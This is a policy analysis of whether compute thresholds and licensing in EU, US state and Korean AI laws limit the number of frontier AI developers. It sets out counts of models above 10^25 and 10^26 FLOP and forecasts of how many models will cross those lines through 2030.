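# Whether licensing and compute thresholds keep the number of frontier AI developers small over time

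## Why the number of frontier developers matters and what a threshold does

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of their time. Few organisations do this because it takes a great deal of money and hardware. Some proposals for reducing catastrophic risk from AI would keep the number small by law, either by requiring a licence or by setting a compute threshold, a line drawn at a certain amount of training computation. Their rationale is that each additional organisation building the most powerful systems adds another chance of a fatal mistake, such as releasing a model that helps users make a biological weapon or losing control of a model that acts on its own.

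A threshold of this kind could plausibly keep the number of frontier developers small at first, but it is less clear whether it would still do so several years later, when chips cost less, training methods have improved and more companies have the money to use both.

### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose that each developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that there are n developers. The chance that any one of them gets through the period safely is 1 − p. If the risks are equal and independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one fails is

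1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, but if it were 2%, for example, the formula would give 7.8% with 4 developers and 21.5% with 12. When p is small, the result is close to n times p, so tripling the number of developers nearly triples the risk.

Independence is a doubtful assumption. If all the developers train their models by the same method, and the method has a hidden flaw, they may fail together or not at all. If all the risk is shared in this way, the total is 2% whether there are four developers or four hundred, and limiting their number does not reduce it. A milder case is probably closer to the truth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared method is fatally flawed, and each developer adds a separate 1% risk. Each developer alone still carries a risk of about 2%, but the total is now 4.9% for 4 developers and 12.2% for 12. Going from 4 to 12 adds about 7 percentage points,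 compared with about 14 under full independence.

The formula also fails in a race, because p then depends on what rivals are doing. Developers who fear being overtaken may test less and release sooner. If a race raised each developer's risk to 6%, four developers would have a combined risk of 21.9%, slightly higher than that of twelve unhurried developers at 2% each. Limiting the number of developers might slow such a race, but not necessarily, since two can compete as intensely as ten.

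The risks are also unlikely to be equal. Three careful developers with a 1% risk each and one careless developer with a 10% risk give a total risk of 12.7%, most of it from the careless one. Risk therefore depends on which developers remain at the frontier as well as how many. Other things being equal, fewer developers means less risk, but a limit on their number could also change those other things and cancel the reduction.

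### Training compute and what it stands for

Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models need something they can count, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of the measure, distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several US laws, a developer would need some 530,000 A100s for a week, or about 10,000 for a year. A real training run would need more, because chips seldom work at full speed.

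A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten times the compute of a run of 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated the hardware cost at about $70 million for the larger run and $7 million for the smaller one. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and left out staff and all the experiments that come before the final run, so the full cost is higher. They also reported that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the compute used in the largest runs grows tenfold in about twenty months.

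Compute matters to a regulator only because it is an indirect indicator of danger. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability at practical tasks, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes and will rely on it for more. All three relations are loose. Some abilities appear suddenly as loss declines, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk."

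Thresholds are based on training compute because the alternatives are worse in practice. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but can test capability only once there is a model to test. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Compute is also hard to game. A company that trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model, whereas a company may be able to make a model look harmless by deliberately scoring poorly on a capability test.

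The weak point is the phrase "using the same methods." Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is known as improving algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler treat this as natural progress that regulators can adjust for, and that may be enough for their purpose of deciding which models deserve a closer look. Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for anyone who hopes a fixed FLOP threshold will keep a given capability in a few hands, because models trained with that amount of compute keep getting more capable.

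There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. Later work, such as fine-tuning on narrower data, usually took around 1% as much compute when they wrote, but it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU and the US states also count the compute used in later work. This closes part of the gap between measured compute and capability, but the total still doesn't reflect the full improvement.

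### Coverage thresholds and ceilings

A compute threshold, set in FLOP, can be a coverage threshold, which triggers duties for whoever crosses it, or a ceiling, which nobody may cross. Some ceilings make an exception for licence holders.

According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, classifies a company as a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The company must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers whose revenue exceeds a set amount have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Any number of companies may train models above the compute threshold, provided they file the required documents.

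A ceiling at the same level would be a statute that forbade training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Under it, the thirteenth company would have to persuade a regulator to grant it a licence, and its success would depend on whether the regulator licenses every applicant who meets the standard or caps the number of licences.

A coverage threshold can limit the number of developers only indirectly, by making entry more expensive. Under SB 53 the extra expense looks small. The Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the larger developers are liable to them. Even on Heim and Koessler's low estimate, the hardware for a single training run at the threshold costs $70 million, so a company that can fund one can also afford to comply. Heim and Koessler proposed compute thresholds as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, not as a way to limit the number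 of developers. They would leave most decisions about safety measures to the tests that follow.

New York and Illinois have gone a step further by creating registers of large frontier developers, though the wording resembles a cap on their number. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model under the New York law without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists owners, addresses and points of contact, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same clause, to apply from January 2027, with a fee. Officials learn from the registers who is at the frontier, but the clauses give them no power to keep a newcomer out.

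The two kinds of line produce two counts of developers that are easy to confuse. Covered developers are those a given law's duties apply to, while capable developers are those able to build a system with a given dangerous capability, whether or not any law covers them. The attempts arithmetic concerns the number of capable developers. A legislature can halve the number of covered developers by raising a coverage threshold, but this doesn't immediately change the number of capable developers.

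### The compute lines in law

The 10^26 threshold entered US law with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers above the threshold to notify the federal government and share the results of safety tests. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and a general-purpose model above it counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. According to Heim and Koessler, in mid-2024 every officially reported model was below the American threshold, while some frontier models were above the European one and others below it. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025, applied the 10^26 threshold to exporting a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) from the United States.

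| Rule | Date | Line in FLOP | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 10^25 | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | January 2025 | 10^26 | Rescinded May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, final version March 2026 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
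| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10^26, with other criteria | In force, fines mostly deferred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

South Korea's entry is less certain than the rest, but its threshold is probably in force. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, treats the rule as in effect since 22 January 2026. It lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP beside two other criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so compute alone may not bring a model under the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of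 the Framework Act*, an entry in a policy tracker, conflicts with the guide because it reports that the final decree left out the safety provisions the ministry had drafted. But Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported a month before the law took effect that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted, and the US guide describes the safety duties as something companies must now prepare for.

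Federal law may soon regulate frontier developers too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties in several areas. In November, one of its two sponsors released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force.

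None of the seven rules limits how many companies may train models above its threshold, so if these laws keep the number of frontier developers small, it will be as a side effect.

### Four premises

The argument that a bar keeps catastrophic risk down by keeping developers few needs four things to be true:

1. Few developers are above the bar at the start.
2. The bar goes on separating those few from the rest.
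3. What can be built below the bar is not dangerous enough to matter.
4. The few above it do not multiply their own attempts.

The evidence in the following sections will be held against these premises, which do not all fail for the same reasons.

Whether few developers are above the threshold at the start can be settled by counting them, and the count depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers every developer that a threshold of 10^26 does, and probably several more.

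Over time, a fixed threshold mainly loses its ability to separate those few developers from the rest. Six of the seven thresholds in the table use the figure that Executive Order 14110 introduced in October 2023. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they were 64 times larger three years later, and a company could be far behind the leaders and still exceed the threshold. Falling hardware prices also weaken the separation, because they let companies with smaller budgets afford the same number of operations. A ceiling could preserve the separation for longer than a coverage threshold, but only if the authority enforcing it can refuse applicants and detect developers that never apply.

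The risk from developers below the threshold is easy to overlook because each one may look harmless. If a hundred developers train models below it, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. That is more than the 7.8% from four developers above the threshold, even though the illustrative risk for each of those four is twenty times higher. Every improvement in algorithmic efficiency lets those hundred developers build more capable models. The number of developers above a threshold set in FLOP can therefore stay at four while the number of capable developers grows.

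In the premise about multiplied attempts, n should count attempts rather than companies, because a company can risk a fatal mistake more than once. It does so with each new model it trains, and perhaps with each model it uses internally before release. If four developers each make three such attempts, and each attempt carries a 2% risk, the total risk across the twelve attempts is again 21.5%. A licence that held the field to four companies but let each run three times as many projects would leave the risk as high as it would be with twelve companies.

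## How many developers were above the thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Published counts for California's 10^26 FLOP threshold range from no models to eight companies. Some are wrong, but much of the disagreement arises because people count different things.

### Four things to count

Models above the threshold are the easiest thing to count. The number of developers with at least one such model is usually smaller, because a successful developer keeps training new ones. Most published counts rely on a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, eight of them made by OpenAI.

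The number of developers that a law covers can be higher or lower than the number above its compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives several reasons. Neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that its developer trains and offers only elsewhere. Epoch estimates that ByteDance trained Doubao-pro with more than 10^25 FLOP, for example, but ByteDance would have no EU duties for the model if it offered it only in China. The EU AI Act also applies only to general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify. Kumar and Manning thought the Act might not apply to models already on the market when its duties began in August 2025, which would exempt every released model on Epoch's list. The number covered could also be higher, because a company that has never trained a large model might become covered by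 modifying someone else's.

Capable developers are the hardest to count, because a developer can build a strong model without crossing any threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, would fall below California's threshold. Yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek also has no model among Epoch's 33, so a count at the lower European threshold would miss it too. The government tests show that a developer below both thresholds can matter to a regulator, although they revealed weak safeguards and did not establish that DeepSeek can build a system with a particular dangerous capability.

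### From three organisations to twelve at 10^25

The count for the European threshold rose quickly after 2023.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Organisations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 11 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 11 or 12 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 |

The first three model counts come from Kumar and Manning, who took them from Epoch AI's data, and the last comes from Epoch AI's published list. Sorting that list by developer and release date produces the right-hand column. The four models from 2023 were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection.

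By mid-2025 OpenAI had eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu had two each. The other four organisations, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco, had one each.

Nearly all the new organisations joined the list in 2024. In the first half of 2025 the list grew by about nine models but only one organisation, Huawei, because most of the new models came from developers already on it. Three organisations had crossed the 10^25 threshold when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and at least twelve had by the time the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The premise that few developers start above this threshold was therefore true when legislators chose it but doubtful by the time it took effect.

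Kumar and Manning also measured how concentrated training was, using the share of each year's total training compute that went into the largest run. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 37% of the total in 2023, and GPT-4o, the largest run they recorded for 2024, took about 10%. The total was therefore enough compute for two or three runs of the largest size in 2023 and about ten in 2024, which is close to the number of organisations in the table. This match isn't independent confirmation, because both sets of figures come from Epoch's database. One developer can also carry out several of the runs, so the number of runs may differ from the number of developers.

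OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together trained 19 of the 33 models. If each model counts as one attempt and carries the illustrative 2% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 5.9% for three attempts and 31.9% for 19. None of the 19 models caused a catastrophe, but that three developers trained so many is evidence against the premise that the few developers above the thresholds will not make many attempts each.

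### How reliable the estimates are

Few developers disclose their training compute, so Epoch estimated it. Epoch looked for models among recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, the top entries in the main benchmark rankings (including two Chinese ones), and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When a developer had disclosed either the size of the model and its training data or the chips used and the length of the training run, Epoch calculated the compute from those figures.

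Epoch estimated the compute of many other models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known. To check the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold.

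Epoch believed another 22 models were below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that they were above it. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55 rather than 33. Epoch included some of these models only because of their ranking and their developers' resources, since it had too little information to estimate their compute.

The count of organisations is also sensitive to the exact threshold. Doubling it to 2 × 10^25 would have left eight organisations above it, because Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia have no model estimated at that level or higher. But an error in the estimate for one Google model would not change the count, because Google has five others.

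Counts also vary with the definition of a model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The list of 33 includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, counting only new training runs would remove both entries. OpenAI would count as one developer under either rule, which is a reason to prefer counts of developers for measuring how many organisations are taking part.

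### Who was above 10^26 in 2025

The counts were much smaller at the American threshold of 10^26, so the compute estimate for a single model affected them more. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported two publicly available models above the threshold. A month later, Epoch AI wrote that the first such model in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released that February. In October, the Carnegie Endowment still described "only a few models" above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

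xAI's place is fairly secure. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26, and it would still be above the threshold if the estimate were three times too high.

OpenAI's place above the threshold is much less certain. Its largest model in early 2025 was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at 6.4 × 10^25, well below 10^26. On that estimate, GPT-4.5 is not a reason to count OpenAI. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. With these estimates, two developers are still above the threshold, but they are xAI and Anthropic instead of xAI and OpenAI.

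An ordinary error in either estimate would move that model across the threshold. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is too high by the same factor, the true figure is about 6.8 × 10^25, which is below it. Epoch's notes give a range for Opus 4 of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold.

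The figure for GPT-4.5 in particular may be too low. Epoch seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people considered the model disappointing. If GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size, this method would underestimate its size.

Outsiders also don't know whether GPT-5, which followed in the summer of 2025, was above 10^26 operations, though OpenAI presumably does. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train it than to pre-train GPT-4.5. OpenAI had turned to reasoning training, which improves a model after pre-training and for a time gave comparable gains at much lower cost. The American state laws count this later training too, so GPT-5 might be above 10^26 in total even if its pre-training was not.

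It is even less clear whether Google had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch thinks Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train but gives no figure for it. The number of developers above 10^26 at that time was therefore probably between one and four.

Brookings gave both of the extreme figures mentioned at the start in its explanation of SB 53. It wrote that no current model meets the compute threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the training runs of the day. This is wrong if Epoch is even roughly right, since GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023 and Grok-3 later passed it. Brookings also wrote that the law covers five to eight companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It apparently treated high revenue alone as enough, but Carnegie explains that most of the duties apply only to companies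 with both high revenue and a model above the compute threshold. Epoch reviewed Microsoft's recent releases closely and listed none of them as reaching even 10^25.

### The missing estimates for 2026

No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026 (models whose weights the developer keeps private), such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still had 33 entries and lacked GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from summer 2025. Its newest count therefore describes mid-2025.

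In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either no developer kept up with the trend, or one did and outsiders couldn't tell.

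Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Secrecy also makes it hard to count the developers above a threshold. Some people put xAI's largest run at 10^27 FLOP, which Transformer calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10^26.

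Spending suggests that the number of developers above 10^26 has grown since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Heim and Koessler's low estimate for the hardware cost of a run at the threshold, $70 million, is less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic had very likely trained a model above 10^26 by then, but its total spending doesn't show how much went into any one run.

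Some trade sites give later numbers that are less precise than they look. In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions credited Epoch with a count of 12 models above 10^25. In May it raised the figure to more than 30 and described this as a rise within about two weeks, but Epoch had already counted 30 a year earlier. The first article most likely reported organisations as models, since Epoch's list contains exactly 12 organisations. The second article also puts growth in frontier training compute between 2023 and 2026 at about 44 times a year, while Epoch's own summary gives about five times a year. Neither article is good evidence of a change in 2026.

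### Frameworks, signatures and memberships

There are no compute figures for 2026, so the next best evidence is what companies have signed or published. The risk frameworks that SB 53 requires of large developers should be the most useful. Anthropic announced its framework before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI published one in May, according to TensorFeed, an unsigned news site and a weak source. Publishing a framework suggests that a company considers itself covered by the law, or expects to be soon, so this is indirect evidence that both companies are above 10^26.

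Nobody appears to have published a full count of the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still treat which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing it. The number of covered developers therefore remains uncertain more than a year after the governor signed the law.

The European Commission publishes a list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is slightly different from a list of developers above the thresholds. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and one of its chapters covers safety and security. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the list in the Commission's *The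 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies for the whole code, plus xAI for the safety chapter only.

Not all 22 signatories of the safety chapter are frontier developers. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models, but it lets providers sign even if they neither have such a model nor plan to build one. The signatories include IBM, ServiceNow and several small European firms. Only five of the twelve organisations on Epoch's list have signed: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Meta refused, and none of the Chinese developers has signed.

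On 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, one set concerned safety and went to recipients the Commission has not named, some of them developers of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These companies belong to the much wider class of general-purpose providers, which includes companies that have trained nothing close to 10^25 FLOP, so their number is not a count of developers above the threshold. It is close to the number of models on Epoch's list only by coincidence.

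The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is more selective. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) names its four founders as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, and its later news, which runs into 2026, mentions no further members. To join, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and make a financial commitment of at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The member list can therefore include companies that have never trained a frontier model and omit companies that have trained one but chose not to join.

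In August 2026 the US government also brought together leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, at a White House meeting on regulating frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 29 September six companies, the same five and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported that month.

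The following table compares these lists for the main companies. The compute figures are the highest that Epoch gives for each developer, and a dash means that Epoch lists no model above 10^25.

| Company | Highest estimate in FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | EU safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
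| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a model above 10^25 FLOP and appear on all three lists. The voluntary lists partly reflect politics and willingness to cooperate, which is why xAI, with the largest known training run, is missing from the Forum. They also leave out the Chinese developers. A regulator who used them to identify who could build a dangerous system would miss Zhipu and DeepSeek but include two companies with no model on Epoch's list.

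### Entrants, exits and the present frontier

Nine of the twelve organisations on Epoch's list crossed 10^25 after the end of 2023, though several of them, such as Anthropic and Meta, had been training large models for years. xAI and Mistral were newcomers, and Kumar and Manning mention both, along with Inflection, as joining established developers at the frontier. Inflection has since most clearly left the frontier. Its last model on the list, Inflection-2.5, came out in March 2024, and Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff that same month. Mistral, Nvidia and Aramco stayed in business, but their largest listed models used less than a twentieth of the compute of Grok-3. Epoch's list is cumulative, so the total doesn't fall when a developer leaves the frontier or falls behind.

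Only five organisations on the list have a model with at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch tracks the same five as the leading developers in its 2026 data on chip use, where xAI appears under its new name, SpaceXAI. It is hard to say whether this group has grown since 2023. Kumar and Manning found 11 models from that year within a factor of ten of the largest, but they did not sort them by developer.

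The leading group is even smaller when judged by performance. OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic set every record between November 2025 and June 2026 on the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to data from Epoch AI. xAI set none, although it had the largest known training run throughout that period. Transformer reported that xAI's Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some observers blamed weaker training methods.

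Nobody has published a count of capable developers, and any count would depend on the capability and the date. Besides the five leading developers, Epoch AI studies six leading Chinese firms. In October 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight model on its cyber benchmarks, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was six to seven months behind the best closed models. At least one more developer may therefore have gained, by the end of 2026, a dangerous cyber capability that only the leaders had that spring, whether or not anyone new had crossed a compute threshold.

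## Forecasts of how many models will cross a fixed compute threshold

The public counts stop in mid-2025, so figures for later years must come from forecasts. Two research groups each published a forecast in the spring of 2025, five weeks apart. They estimated how many models will exceed thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but not how many developers will train them.

### Kumar and Manning's method

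Kumar and Manning estimated how much computation the world would devote to AI and then how many models of each size would be trained with it. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 that Epoch AI classes as notable. A notable model is highly cited, widely used, state of the art or historically important, or cost more than $1 million to train. They left out 2024 because that year's records were probably incomplete.

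Kumar and Manning first projected the compute used for all AI work, both training new models and running finished ones. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had total AI compute growing only 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at a median of 4.1-fold a year.

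They then assigned 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and other internal work.

Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that each year's largest run uses between 5% and 50% of the total, which sets the size of the largest model. Below that size, they followed the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most compute went into the largest models. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, those ten to a hundred times smaller used about 9%, and those a hundred to a thousand times smaller used about 1%.

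Finally, they drew models at random from each band until the models had used up the band's compute, and counted those above each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
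|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast for the end of 2028, two thirds of the models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP are still below 10^27, and three models are above 10^28. Most models above the threshold would therefore have used less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest. Only the largest one or two runs had crossed the threshold in early 2025, but by the end of 2028 it would mainly cover models well behind the frontier.

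### Why the total speeds up without growing exponentially

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. This growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, because the total grows by a smaller factor each year, from 1.96 in 2025 to 1.41 in 2028.

The method gives each tenfold band of model sizes about ten times as much compute as the band below it, but each model in the band also needs about ten times as much. Each band therefore contains roughly the same number of models, about 15 a year in the median forecast. The number of new models above a fixed threshold then depends on how many bands fit between the threshold and the largest run.

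If the largest run grows about fourfold a year, it moves up by about 0.6 of a band each year. At 15 models per band, each year should bring about nine more new models than the year before, and the forecast shows an increase of eight to ten. The yearly additions therefore grow by a roughly constant amount, rather than by a constant factor as they would in exponential growth.

This also means the forecast doesn't depend on rapid growth in the number of models near the frontier. Even if that number stayed constant, the total above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year because the frontier would keep moving further above it.

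### How far the assumptions matter

Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with other assumptions. The following medians are for the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 81 |
| Total compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 | 64 |
| Total compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 | 101 |
| Largest run tends to take a bigger share | 137 | 68 |
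| Training takes 70–90% of compute | 221 | 105 |
| Smaller models take more of the compute | 359 | 113 |

The fifth row uses training shares from another Epoch model. Its forecast looks too high, because with those shares the method gives 46 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, while Epoch had counted 24 by then. The last row makes a rough correction for small models missing from the database, which affects the lower threshold much more than the higher one.

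In their main forecast, Kumar and Manning favoured smaller shares of compute for the largest run because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. Without that preference, the median number of models above 10^26 falls from 81 to 68. Part of the forecast growth therefore comes from assuming that the frontier will become more crowded, so citing that part as evidence of crowding would be circular.

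Kumar and Manning tested the method by using it to reproduce the counts of models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for each year from 2020 to 2023. All twelve true counts fell inside the 90% intervals, but this is limited evidence that the method is accurate, partly because they had fitted it to data from those same years. In four of the twelve cases the forecast and the count were both zero, and some of the intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the true count was 54.

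The 2024 figure is a somewhat better test, since the forecasters left that year out of the fitting. Their median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch counted 24. But the forecasters had set the training compute of the largest 2024 model to its estimated value, so they didn't have to predict how far the frontier would move.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI began with a number of models and estimated how large each would be, whereas Kumar and Manning began with a stock of compute and estimated how many models it could train.

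Epoch's projection has six inputs. Hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run determine how much compute the largest training run uses. The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute across models. Epoch adjusted that distribution so that the assumed number of models fell above the one-tenth mark, drew a size for each model from it, and counted the models above each threshold.

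In the median scenario, past trends continue to 2030. Each year, spending on the largest training run triples, its compute grows 4.6-fold, and the number of notable models rises by 18%. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors, and spending levels off after companies finish the clusters they are already building. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation.

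| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

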